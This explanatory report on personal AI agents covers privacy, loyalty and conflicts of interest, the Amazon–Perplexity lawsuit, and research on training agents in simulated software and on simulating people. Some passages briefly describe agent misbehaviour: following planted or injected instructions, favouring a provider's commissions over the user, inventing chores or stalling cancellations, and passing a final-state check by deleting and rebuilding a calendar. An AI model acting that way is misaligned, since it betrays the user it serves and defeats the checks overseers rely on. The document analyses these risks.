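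Meta's Muse is the subject of a similar dispute. Amazon says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details, and that it scrapes data from their accounts. Meta says it keeps login details in secure storage, where the agent can use them without reading them (Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). This would protect a password if the model followed an injected instruction, but it would not protect the order history, which the agent has to read to be useful.

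In 2025, OpenAI kept screenshots and browsing records from Operator for up to 90 days after a user deleted them. Keeping less data would reduce the harm from a theft, but an agent can't use last year's bookings to choose a seat if it no longer has them.

Much of this information is about people who never agreed to let an agent use it. Other people wrote most of what is in an inbox. A shopping account holds the addresses of people the owner has sent presents to, and a shared calendar can show when a colleague is at the hospital. Only the account's owner sees the consent screen, so several agents may store a good deal of information about someone who has never used one.

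European data protection law exempts individuals who handle information for purely personal purposes, such as keeping an address book, but not the companies that provide the tools for doing so. A correspondent could in principle ask such a company what it holds about them, but would first have to know which of their friends had an agent and who ran it.

### Whose interests the agent serves

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a study led by Google DeepMind, distinguishes between trust in an assistant's competence, or whether it can do what it is supposed to do, and trust in its alignment, or whether it is trying to do the right thing for the user. People can roughly judge competence from results, but they have much less evidence about alignment. If an assistant books a slightly worse hotel to serve someone else's interests, the booking still looks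 like an honest choice.

The study describes alignment as a relationship between four parties: the assistant, its user, its developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it favours one of them too much over another. An agent that books six restaurants for the same evening and cancels five at the last minute favours its user over everyone else. A shopping agent that steers its user towards the developer's partners favours the developer over the user, and Google itself earns most of its revenue from advertising. The study is an analysis and includes no experiment to show how often either kind of misalignment happens.

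A small calculation with invented numbers shows how a conflict of interest can work. Suppose an agent gives each product the score

*V* + λ*R*,

where *V* is what the purchase is worth to the user after paying for it, *R* is what the provider earns from it and λ is the weight the agent puts on the provider's earnings. One kettle has a *V* of $10 and earns the provider nothing. Another has a *V* of $8 and pays a commission of $3. A loyal agent, with λ at zero, buys the first. Once λ passes two-thirds, it buys the second. The user loses $2 and will almost certainly not notice, but over 100 purchases the loss comes to $200.

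Reinforcement learning can produce the same behaviour without anyone at the company writing such a rule, if developers reward a model for revenue or for how often users come back. Rewarding return visits is the less obvious danger, because an agent trained that way might invent chores to seem useful, or put off a task that would let its user cancel a subscription.

Companies already have financial incentives to build agents that favour them over their users. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it charged merchants a fee and said the fee did not affect which products appeared. It began testing advertisements in early 2026 and promised that they would not affect ChatGPT's answers. Meta earns almost all its revenue from advertising, and since December 2025 it has used conversations with its Meta AI chatbot to choose ads in most countries. These incentives do not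 prove that any agent favours its provider. But a company can charge users a subscription and also take a commission, so Gates's hope that users would secure agents' loyalty by paying for them addresses only part of the problem.

### Proposals for a duty of loyalty

Lawyers and trustees have long worked under rules for such conflicts. As fiduciaries, they must put the interests of the people they serve ahead of their own. The legal scholar Jack Balkin argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that online companies should owe their users comparable duties, because users depend on them and can't see what they do with personal information. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues extended the idea to AI systems in *AI Loyalty* (2020). They wanted developers to consider loyalty from the design stage and to tell users about conflicts of interest.

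Lina Khan and David Pozen replied to Balkin in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, which would conflict with a duty of loyalty to users. A doctor's income doesn't normally depend on acting against patients, whereas the interests of a company that sells targeted advertising are constantly opposed to its users'. Khan and Pozen thought a duty strict enough to be effective would forbid that business, while a mild one would make it look respectable and distract lawmakers from breaking up dominant firms. Balkin answered that directors have to obey the law even when it costs shareholders money, so a statute could resolve the conflict between the two duties.

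The second objection is easier to answer for a personal agent than for a social network. Like a broker, an agent acts for one person and spends that person's money, and brokers already work under duties to their clients. But a duty does little good if nobody can detect a breach, and no user will go to court over $2 on a kettle. Auditors would have to look for a pattern. They could give an agent the same errands many times, change only which seller pays a commission, and see whether its choices changed.

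### Agents as shoppers

Researchers have run shopping experiments of this kind, though mainly to find out how sellers can influence agents. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop where they could vary each product's position, price, rating and labels. The agents generally preferred lower prices and better ratings, as people do, but how strongly depended on the model. A product's position on the page affected every model's choices, but the models favoured different positions. They tended to avoid products labelled as sponsored and to favour ones that the shop had endorsed. When a seller's own agent made small changes to a product description, sales sometimes rose substantially.

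In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), agents for 100 customers looked for restaurants and home repairs among agents for 300 businesses. With ideal search results, the best models came close to the best possible outcome for customers. They did worse as the market grew, and they often accepted the first reasonable offer. Answering quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times greater than offering better quality. Some models also trusted false credentials or followed planted instructions.

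In these simulations, the agents had no reason to favour anyone except the customer, yet they sometimes made poor purchases. That makes disloyalty harder to prove, because a provider can blame a poor choice on an ordinary weakness of the model. It also means that businesses will adapt to agents, as they have to search engines, so tests from 2025 are a poor guide to real markets where sellers have had time to learn.

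### Amazon and Perplexity

The finding about sponsored products suggests that agents could reduce a large shop's advertising income. Amazon took in about $56 billion from advertising in 2024, much of it from sellers who pay for a good position in search results. That position is worth less if an agent skips sponsored results or ranks them lower.

On 4 November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet agent can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud because the agent did not identify itself and Perplexity had refused to stop. It also said the agent worsened the shopping experience and put customers' data at risk. Perplexity called the suit a threat to user choice and wrote that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor" (CX Dive). According to FindLaw, Perplexity argued that Amazon was really worried about shoppers seeing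 fewer advertisements, which Amazon disputed.

Perplexity and Amazon both presented themselves as the customer's defender, but both had other interests. Aravind Srinivas, Perplexity's chief executive, said in April 2025 that one reason to build a browser was to learn what people did outside Perplexity's app so the company could target advertisements better. Amazon's Buy for Me feature makes purchases on other retailers' websites, and some small shops complained in early 2026 that Amazon had listed their goods without asking.

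On 9 March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of Amazon customers' accounts, reasoning that a customer's permission could not replace Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit appeals court paused the order about a week later (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)) and threw it out on 4 August. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, applies to AI agents (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

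The decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. The judges treated the agent as a tool and held that its user is the one accessing them. Their reason was that Comet runs on the customer's own computer, which exchanges pages with Amazon, while Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and return instructions without contacting Amazon directly. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) contrasts this with an earlier case that Facebook won against a company whose own systems had sent messages through Facebook's site. Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law failed for the same reason.

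The judges also considered the harm to Amazon, which had argued that the agent might not choose the best price or product. They found this evidence weak and abstract. The market experiments partly support Amazon's concern, but a bad choice would mostly harm the customer. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

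Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the agent "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September, in the latest decision in the case, the court left its ruling in place. The decision concerns only a temporary order, so the main case continues in the district court, and Amazon can still argue that agents break its terms of service.

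On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. In it, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a great deal, because the judges relied on an account of how Comet's parts communicate. On 20 September, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Constantin reports that Amazon's notice to customers cited the conditions of use they had accepted.

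The ruling may protect Comet better than it protects newer agents. Cooley advises developers that agents that don't go through the user's computer carry more legal risk, and the judges left open whether access by a more independent agent would count as access by its maker. OpenAI's dots and Instinct each work on their own computer, so their requests to a shop's website don't come from the customer's machine.

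## Research that trained agents in simulated worlds

An agent that learns by trial and error can't practise in a real shop, because it would place thousands of wrong orders before it got one right, and the shop would block it long before then. Some researchers therefore wanted agents to develop general abilities in simulated worlds first and do useful work later. In October 2022, Generally Intelligent, the startup that became Imbue, was training agents to look for fruit on a simulated island, and it listed personal assistants among the eventual uses of its research.

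A simulation offers almost unlimited practice, because a computer can run many copies at once and reset each one after every attempt. Failure does no harm either, since an agent that falls off a cliff or deletes every file can start again. Researchers also hoped that varied tasks would force agents to generalise. For example, an agent that sees a different web form each time has to learn to look for the button instead of memorising where it is.

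### Universe and World of Bits

OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) describes a platform of about a thousand games, browser tasks and other programs, which an agent operated as a person would, by looking at a screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. OpenAI gave the example of AlphaGo, which had beaten the world champion at Go but could not have learned another board game from an explanation of its rules. OpenAI thought this narrowness came partly from training each agent from scratch on a single task, and wanted one agent that would carry its experience from task to task. Clark (2016), who worked at OpenAI, announced the product in *Issue 19* of the newsletter Import AI and called environments and computing power, rather than fixed datasets, AI's "new strategic battleground".

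Universe's browser tasks included the first 80 toy web pages of MiniWoB, the benchmark described earlier. In a more realistic task, the agent had to search a travel site for a particular flight. The site was a recorded copy so that the agent wouldn't book real flights. OpenAI expected later agents to manage email and calendars.

In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) turned this kind of recording into a method. They paid people online to write questions and demonstrate, with mouse and keyboard, how to answer them on real websites. The researchers saved the traffic between browser and website and replayed it offline, so every attempt started from the same page even if the real site had changed.

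Agents learned some tasks quickly. On a high-speed version of the video game Pong, OpenAI's agent scored +17 after an hour of training, while people scored −11. Some browser tasks were much harder, because agents exploring by trial and error rarely found a reward. OpenAI could solve those tasks by training the agent to imitate human demonstrations.

### Ten clicks without a reward

Researchers call this problem sparse reward: the agent earns nothing until it has done a whole series of things right. Suppose a task takes ten correct clicks and the page offers 50 options each time. An agent that clicks at random succeeds with probability

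(1/50)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 10<sup>−17</sup>,

or about once in 10<sup>17</sup> attempts. Every other attempt scores zero, whether the agent went wrong at the first click or the last.

The table compares this agent with two that have some help. The times are based on 1,420 attempts a minute, the rate of OSGym, a recent training system described below.

| Agent | Average attempts to the first success | Time |
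|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random, with a reward only at the end | 10<sup>17</sup> | 130 million years |
| Clicks at random, but gets a reward for each correct click and remembers it | 500 | 21 seconds |
| Already chooses the right click half the time | 1,024 | 43 seconds |

The agent in the second row needs someone to define a reward for every step of every task, while the agent in the third row needs knowledge from elsewhere, such as demonstrations or a language model.

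The calculation is too pessimistic for most real tasks because they have more than one correct route. Researchers can also start training with easier tasks. *Learning to Navigate the Web* describes an agent that trained on smaller, automatically generated instructions. It succeeded every time on several difficult World of Bits tasks without human demonstrations. The tasks still used toy web pages, although some of the forms had up to 100 elements.

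### XLand

DeepMind's XLand generated both the landscape and the rules of each game. A player's goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, or to keep an opponent in sight. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on about 700,000 such games. The agent could also play Capture the Flag, which was not among the training games.

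Training on a fixed mix of tasks did not work. The researchers had to keep adjusting the tasks to their agents' current abilities so that the agents always had something they could learn. The final agent scored some reward on every test level that a person could solve. This is a low bar, because players in XLand earn reward for every moment their goal is met, even if they meet it only briefly and by luck.

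The better evidence for training in simulation came from training the agent further. About 30 minutes of extra practice on a new game could drastically improve its score, while agents that started the same game from scratch often failed completely. The earlier practice had clearly made new games easier to learn. But all the games shared the same physics, controls and small set of objects, so the result is weak evidence that the practice would help with a spreadsheet.

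### Avalon

Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues (2022) built *Avalon* to measure generalisation in a richer world that other researchers could use. DeepMind had not released XLand, and XLand's agents received an explicit description of their goal, which Avalon's agents did not. In all 20 Avalon tasks, the agent had to find food and stay alive, with the same controls and reward, and only the world differed between tasks.

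A program generated each world with its own terrain, plants and animals, and shaped it so that the agent needed a particular skill. For the task "climb", it put the food where an agent could reach it only by climbing. For "bridge", it put a chasm in the way. The 16 basic tasks had one piece of food and at most one obstacle. Four compositional tasks combined several skills:

- "Navigate" placed a series of obstacles between the agent and the food.
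- "Find" did the same, but the food might be out of sight at the start.
- "Gather" had several fruits to collect.
- "Survive" could include anything from the other tasks.

The reward was the change in the agent's energy, which increased when it ate and decreased when a predator attacked it or it fell too far. The agent received this reward at every moment, but it was positive only after a meal, so it was in effect sparse. The agent would have learned more easily from a reward for each step towards the food, but the researchers would have had to write a separate rule for nearly every task.

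The agent received a 96-by-96-pixel image with the distance to each point. It moved its head, body and hands much as a person does in virtual reality. For comparison, 32 volunteers wearing headsets played the 1,000 test worlds for about 215 hours in total. On the resulting scale, the average human score is 1 and the score of an agent acting at random is 0.

The researchers tested three established reinforcement learning algorithms. PPO and IMPALA learn directly which actions tend to bring reward. DreamerV2 also learns to predict how the world will respond to its actions, and trains on those predictions. The researchers trained each algorithm on the 16 basic tasks for 50 million steps, and also ran IMPALA for 500 million.

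| Task | PPO | DreamerV2 | IMPALA | IMPALA, 10 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Avoid a predator | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Climb | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Hunt | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Throw | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Navigate | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Survive | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| All 16 basic tasks | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
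| All 4 compositional tasks | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| All 20 tasks | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

The best agent reached less than a quarter of the human score overall and about 4% on the compositional tasks. Ten times as much training made little difference. These scores depended on a curriculum, which made a task harder after each success and easier after each failure. Without the curriculum, IMPALA did no better than random clicking would in the example above.

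The agents showed some signs of generalisation. They could not learn to climb, descend or avoid predators when trained on one of those tasks alone, but made progress when trained on all the basic tasks together. Agents that had never practised the compositional tasks did at least as well on them as agents that had, though both did very badly.

It is less clear that the agents had special difficulty combining skills. After the long run, IMPALA scored 0.41 on "move", 0.29 on "jump" and 0.33 on "climb". If those scores were probabilities of success, an agent facing all three obstacles in a row would get through 0.41 × 0.29 × 0.33, or about 4%, of the time, which is also its score on "navigate". The scores aren't probabilities and the match is partly luck, but an agent this weak at the separate skills would usually fail the combined tasks even if it combined the skills perfectly.

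Agents could also score well without learning the intended skill. Some reliably opened doors by grabbing the latch and jumping, but showed no sign of understanding latches.

Generally Intelligent also made a safety argument for Avalon. It said the setting was "not intended to transfer capabilities to the real world", so academic researchers could study how agents behave there without making dangerous ones. This is in tension with the company's long-term plan to deploy agents that could do economically useful work. If nothing the agents learned would transfer, researchers could use the simulation to learn about training, but not to train a useful agent.

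### From the island to the browser

About a year after releasing *Avalon* (2022), Imbue added a note to the project page saying it had extended the simulator to support several agents at once and simple language. Imbue reported that carefully tuned versions of PPO did reasonably well on the basic tasks, but that most algorithms "really struggle" with the complex and compositional ones. These results had pushed the company towards agents with more explicit reasoning. It had moved to text-based environments, such as code editors, browsers and computer desktops, and did not expect to develop Avalon much further.

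The results alone don't explain the new direction, since the company could have kept Avalon and looked for better algorithms. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT a month after Avalon, and GPT-4 followed in the spring. By then, a language model was an obvious starting point for anyone who wanted an agent that could plan several steps ahead. Language models work in text, so their knowledge is much more useful to an agent using a browser than to one controlling two virtual hands.

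### Karpathy on games

Andrej Karpathy, who worked on both Universe and World of Bits, told Patel in 2025 that the field's years of reinforcement learning on games were "a misstep", and that the early OpenAI had made it too. He had wanted something more like an accountant and didn't see how games would lead to one.

He was equally critical of his own project, an agent that used a keyboard and mouse on web pages, which he called "way too early". He blamed sparse reward and said researchers had to build the language model first, which corresponds to starting in the third row of the table above.

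Patel put the opposing case, which he associated with the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton. Animals make sense of the world without learning from text, so perhaps an agent should learn from raw experience too. Karpathy replied that animals are born with evolved abilities, which is why a zebra can run minutes after birth. He regards training on internet text as a crude but practical substitute for evolution.

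Results on web tasks support Karpathy's view. *Multimodal Web Navigation with Instruction-Finetuned Foundation Models* reports that an agent built on a foundation model scored higher than people on MiniWoB, whose harder tasks most agents could not complete in 2017. The agent learned from recorded demonstrations, without trial and error.

His criticism applies better to the agents than to the environments. MiniWoB remained a standard test for years. Resettable copies of websites were a good idea in 2016, but no agent could yet learn much from them.

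### Copies of websites and desktops

By 2025, researchers had such agents and began to build practice software on a much larger scale. Real websites are poor places to practise because they require logins, limit how often a visitor can return and can't be reset. In *CUA-Gym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents write 94 imitation web apps and combined them with 16 desktop programs. A researcher can load any starting situation into an app, so the same mail program can open with an empty inbox or weeks of unanswered messages.

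An expert can also spend hours writing a single task, with its starting files and a program that checks the result. Wang and colleagues automated this too:

1. An AI agent creates the starting situation and an example of the finished result.
2. Another agent, which can't see how the example was made, writes a program that scores the result.
3. The agents revise their work until the program can distinguish the finished result from the starting situation.
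4. Language models vote on the quality of the task, and a trial agent attempts it to show that it is possible.

The agents work separately because an agent that wrote both parts would tend to check whether someone had followed its procedure rather than whether the task was done. The method produced 32,112 tasks. *SCALECUA* (2026) describes a similar system that generated more than 24,000 tasks and concentrated practice on those at the edge of the agent's current ability. XLand and Avalon had used a similar idea.

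Running the computers that agents train on has become cheap. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *OSGym*, ran 1,024 copies of a full operating system at once, for as little as 20 to 30 cents per copy per day. They kept the cost low mainly by putting many copies on each machine, since the copies rarely need the processor at the same moment. Collecting a set of demonstrations from existing agents cost $43. Writing good tasks and reliable rewards remained difficult, and Qin and colleagues prepared their 244 tasks by hand.

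*AutoGUIWorld* (2026), from the Hunyuan AI Data Team, creates training examples without running the software they show. A language model plans a series of actions and describes what each should change on the screen. An image generator then edits the current screenshot to show the result. This produced 79,266 training examples, including some for specialised programs that would be expensive to license and install. Because the plan is fixed in advance, the agent learns by imitating it and can't try other actions.

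### What carried over to real software

The table shows success rates or average task scores before and after training, in per cent. OSWorld, macOSWorld and ScienceBoard all use real applications. None of WebArena's websites were among the CUA-Gym apps.

| Training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUA-Gym, smaller model | OSWorld-Verified | 54.5 | 62.1 |
| CUA-Gym, smaller model | WebArena | 40.8 | 44.5 |
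| CUA-Gym, larger model | OSWorld-Verified | 62.2 | 72.6 |
| CUA-Gym, larger model | WebArena | 54.0 | 56.0 |
| AutoGUIWorld | OSWorld | 33.0 | 40.8 |
| AutoGUIWorld | macOSWorld | 28.1 | 45.0 |
| AutoGUIWorld | ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 14.0 | 32.2 |
| AutoGUIWorld | OSWorld, Chrome tasks only | 39.0 | 26.0 |

Practice in simulated software therefore helps agents use real software, whereas Avalon never showed that practice on its simulated island helped with anything outside it. But CUA-Gym's gains were much smaller on WebArena's unfamiliar websites than on OSWorld-Verified, whose office and programming software resembles some of what the agents had practised on. The larger model gained 2.0 points on WebArena and 10.4 on OSWorld-Verified.

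AutoGUIWorld's results are more uneven. Its agent beat one trained on over four times as many examples from human demonstrations, although the two ran with different settings. AutoGUIWorld's agent also got worse at using Chrome, even though 44% of its training examples came from Chrome. The generated examples almost always end in success and contain no unexpected obstacles, so an agent can't learn from them what to do when a page fails to load.

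The sizes of these gains are hard to compare. AutoGUIWorld's agent and the smaller CUA-Gym agent both started from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, but before training that model scored 33.0% in the AutoGUIWorld study and 54.5% in the CUA-Gym study. The studies used different versions of OSWorld and different software around the model. AutoGUIWorld's agent still scored below 54.5% after training, and some of its improvement may have come from learning the test's format.

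Agents may still memorise the tasks they train on. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, trained agents on small sets of OSWorld tasks, with 12 to 24 training and test tasks for each kind of software. When one model was trained with the benchmark's own scoring rules as the reward, it averaged 56% on the tasks it had practised and 30% on new ones. With a trained AI judge providing the reward, it averaged 49% on practised tasks and 32% on new ones.

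Training agents in a wider variety of environments should reduce memorising. *Towards Internet-Scale Training for Agents* found that agents trained only on human demonstrations from a limited set of websites failed to generalise to a wide range of real ones. Adding automatically generated data from many more sites made them about two and a half times as good. Wang and colleagues also credit variety, but their evidence is weaker. Going from 10 environments to 80 with the same number of examples helped modestly, and doubling the examples from those 80 helped considerably more. They didn't try doubling the examples from just 10 environments, so they can't rule out that extra examples could substitute for variety.

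Imbue's preference for text also has a drawback. *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (Xu and Wang, 2026) trained an agent on simulated phone apps using written lists of what was on each screen, which was about seven times cheaper than using screenshots. The agent then completed 87.5% of new versions of its practised tasks from text but only 43.0% from screenshots. It had learned the tasks, but the small model that read the screen for it kept missing the same buttons and labels. Retraining that model on about 2,000 screenshots raised success to 80.9%, but made no measurable difference on apps missing from those screenshots.

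CUA-Gym's imitation apps also leave out real login procedures, slow connections and rare server failures, all of which a personal agent will encounter. Its scoring programs check only the final state, so an agent asked to move one meeting can delete the user's whole calendar, rebuild it with that meeting moved and still get full marks. On a real account, this could send cancellations to everyone invited to the deleted meetings.

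### An assistant that predicts

Google wants the assistant itself to contain a simulation. In *Our vision for building a universal AI assistant* (2025), the company said it was extending its Gemini model into a "world model", which can plan and imagine new experiences by simulating parts of the world. It called this a critical step towards an assistant that acts for its user on any device, and traced the work back to its agents for Go and StarCraft. So Google regards as preparation for a personal assistant the kind of games that Karpathy considers a detour. The announcement contains no experiment that could settle this disagreement.

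An agent running an errand could use a world model to predict the next screen before pressing a button, and so notice that the button places an order instead of showing a price. In Avalon, DreamerV2 learned from predictions of this sort but did no better overall than IMPALA, which made none. Image generators are now far better at predicting screens, but *AutoGUIWorld* reports that about 3% of its generated desktop steps did not match the action meant to cause them. If such errors were independent, a preview of a 20-step errand would be free of them only 54% of the time. Predicting only one step ahead is much more reliable and may be enough to catch an unwanted purchase.

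## Research that simulated people

Some researchers used language models to create simulated people that were not meant to run errands for users. In his early 2024 interview with Foundation Capital, Joon Sung Park placed his own work at Stanford in this category and contrasted it with agents that use tools, for example to order pizza or buy plane tickets.

### Hard-edged and soft-edged problems

Park thought builders of assistants had chosen the harder problem. He used the term hard-edged for tasks such as booking flights, making financial transactions and diagnosing illnesses, where the result is either right or wrong and a mistake can be serious. Soft-edged tasks, such as recommending a film or writing marketing copy, have a range of acceptable results, so a product can be useful while it still makes mistakes. His prime example of a soft-edged task was simulation, since it "only has to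 be 'good enough' for it to start being useful". Earlier assistants such as Clippy had excited people and then frustrated them, and he suspected that founders who took on hard-edged tasks would see much the same, "at least for the foreseeable future".

For about a year his prediction seemed right, as the early companies and devices described above ran into trouble. By late 2026 it looked wrong, because personal agents had become mass-market products and the best computer-use agent completed about nine in ten of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified, which are all hard-edged.

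Park's argument left out an advantage of hard-edged tasks. When a result is either right or wrong, a program can check it, and developers can use the check as a reward in reinforcement learning. Nobody can write a similar check for whether a simulated town behaves like a real one. Park has since described the consequence in Sequoia Capital's *Simulating Humans at Scale*, where he says that the leading models keep getting better at problems with objective answers, while their ability to simulate people has more or less plateaued.

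Developers also found ways to make errands more soft-edged. When one of OpenAI's dots drafts an invoice and waits for approval, the draft only has to be good enough for its owner to correct. Sending it is the hard-edged step. Much of what the journalist Sanuj Bhatia delegated to Instinct, such as summarising his inbox and shortlisting places to stay, was soft-edged too. The distinction is therefore more useful for the steps of an errand than for whole errands. Agents still do the most damage in the hard-edged steps, as with Jason Yeh's unwanted restaurant booking. Ang Li, whose company Simular builds computer-use agents, says that models break in real use because conditions keep changing (Leong, 2026, *Simular AI and Computer Use is the Final Frontier in AI*).

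How good a simulation needs to be depends on its use. Characters in a game only have to be entertaining, but researchers have also simulated how people would respond to public policy, where errors could harm many people. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), in which simulated adults evaluate Canada's national AI strategy, lists earlier simulations of a universal basic income and of efforts to reduce vaccine hesitancy.

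Suppose two vaccination messages would persuade 10% and 12% of the public. A simulation that adds 20 points to both gives estimates that are far too high but still ranks the messages correctly. If it adds 25 points to the first and 20 to the second, it predicts 35% and 32% and ranks them in the wrong order. The simulated conversations could sound equally natural in both cases. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, warn that small choices, such as the wording of a character's description, can produce false differences like this. They add that many policies work by changing incentives or what people see, and that a simulation made only of conversations can't represent those changes.

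Errors in a simulation of people do less harm when it only suggests ideas for someone to test than when a government or company acts on the result without testing it.

### Twenty-five characters in a small town

Park's best-known simulation was *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023). It put 25 characters in Smallville, a virtual town with a cafe, a shop, a college and a park. Each character began with a one-paragraph description. John Lin, for example, runs the pharmacy, loves his family and knows the couple next door. A version of ChatGPT generated each character's actions and speech over two days of game time.

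A character's experiences soon outgrew the model's context window. Summarising them didn't work well. When the researchers asked Isabella, who works at the cafe, what she was passionate about, a summary of all her memories led to a bland answer about events and cleanliness. The program therefore kept every experience as a sentence and retrieved only the most useful ones, using the score

score = α<sub>1</sub> × recency + α<sub>2</sub> × importance + α<sub>3</sub> × relevance.

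The researchers set all three weights (α) to 1. The other terms work as follows:

- Recency is 0.995<sup>*h*</sup>, where *h* is the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the memory.
- Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives when the memory is created. Cleaning a room got 2 and asking a crush on a date got 8.
- Relevance is how similar in meaning the memory is to the current situation.

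The program rescales each term so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

Suppose Maria, a regular customer, walks into the cafe and the program looks for memories Isabella might use in a conversation about the party. The memories below come from the paper, but the numbers are invented. The last four columns show the rescaled terms and their total.

| Isabella's memory | Hours | Rating | Similarity | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
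|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking with Maria about planning a Valentine's Day party | 25 | 7 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Maria studying for a chemistry test over coffee | 3 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 1.58 |
| Setting out the pastries | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 1.17 |
| The refrigerator is empty | 8 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.03 |

If the prompt has room for two memories, Isabella can mention the party and ask about the test. A memory's recency score is multiplied by 0.995 every hour and takes almost six days to halve, so the party conversation still has 0.88 before rescaling. Rescaling reduces this to zero only because the conversation is the oldest of the four memories.

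Retrieval sometimes returned only some of the memories a character needed. When the researchers asked Tom about the party, he said he wasn't sure there was one, but he remembered that he had to discuss the election with Isabella at the party.

Memories alone also led to shallow choices. When the researchers asked Klaus, a student, whom he would spend an hour with, he chose his dormitory neighbour Wolfgang, whom he saw often but hardly knew. The researchers then added "reflection". Whenever the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, two or three times a day, the model read the latest 100 memories and wrote three questions about them. It then retrieved memories relevant to each question and drew conclusions, which the program stored as new memories. With reflection, Klaus chose Maria because they shared an interest in research.

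Planning kept the characters' days coherent. Without it, Klaus had lunch at noon, at 12:30 and again at 1:00. To plan, the model divided the day into five to eight parts, then into hours and finally into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. A character could change the plan if, for example, breakfast burned.

### How believable the characters were

To evaluate the characters, the researchers interviewed them and asked 100 people to rank the answers by believability. Each person ranked answers from the full system, three reduced versions of it and a paid worker writing in character. The researchers converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system for ranking video-game players.

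| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 |
| Without reflection | 26.88 |
| Without reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Paid workers | 22.95 |
| Without memory, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

The order is good evidence that memory, planning and reflection each helped. Beating the workers means less, because the researchers intended the workers' answers as a basic standard, not as the best that people could write. Believability is also a weaker standard than accuracy. The characters were fictional, so there were no real people to compare them with.

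In the full simulation, the researchers gave Isabella the idea of a Valentine's Day party and left the rest to the characters. After two days, 12 others had heard about it and five came. Of the seven who didn't, three had other commitments and four said they were interested but had made no plan to go. Over the same period, the number of pairs who knew each other rose from about 50 to 222, out of a possible 300.

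Other behaviour was less convincing. Some characters discovered the bar and began having lunch there, walked into shops that had closed, or entered a one-person bathroom while someone was using it. The characters were also too agreeable. Isabella accepted almost every suggestion for her party, including a Shakespeare reading and a networking event, and later claimed to be very interested in literature. Simulating two days in Smallville cost thousands of dollars and took several days.

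### Simulating 1,052 real people

Park's next project simulated real people, so the simulations could be checked against them. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, making requests such as "Tell me the story of your life". The participants also completed the General Social Survey (a long-running questionnaire on American attitudes), a personality test, five experiments and five economic games for real money. To simulate a participant, the researchers gave a language model that person's interview transcript and told it to answer as them.

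People don't always give the same answer twice, so the participants repeated the tests two weeks later. The researchers divided each simulation's accuracy by the participant's own consistency. As *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains, a score of 1 means that the simulation matches a participant's original answers as closely as the participant did two weeks later. The 2024 simulations scored 0.85 on the General Social Survey.

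The current version of the study uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and compares several sources of information. The last column below shows each average divided by the participants' average consistency.

| Basis for predicting survey answers | Correct | Relative to the participants |
|---|---|---|
| Sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
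| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Participants' own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The 85% score is less impressive than it sounds, because predicting the same answers for everybody already gets 75%. Measured from that baseline, the interviews cover half the distance to the participants' own consistency, and interviews combined with survey answers cover two-thirds. This is still a real gain, and it doesn't require the whole interview. Removing 80% of each transcript at random lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

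The two-hour life-story interviews helped the model predict participants' survey answers, but not their choices in the economic games, such as how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations using both interviews and surveys were wrong by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21.

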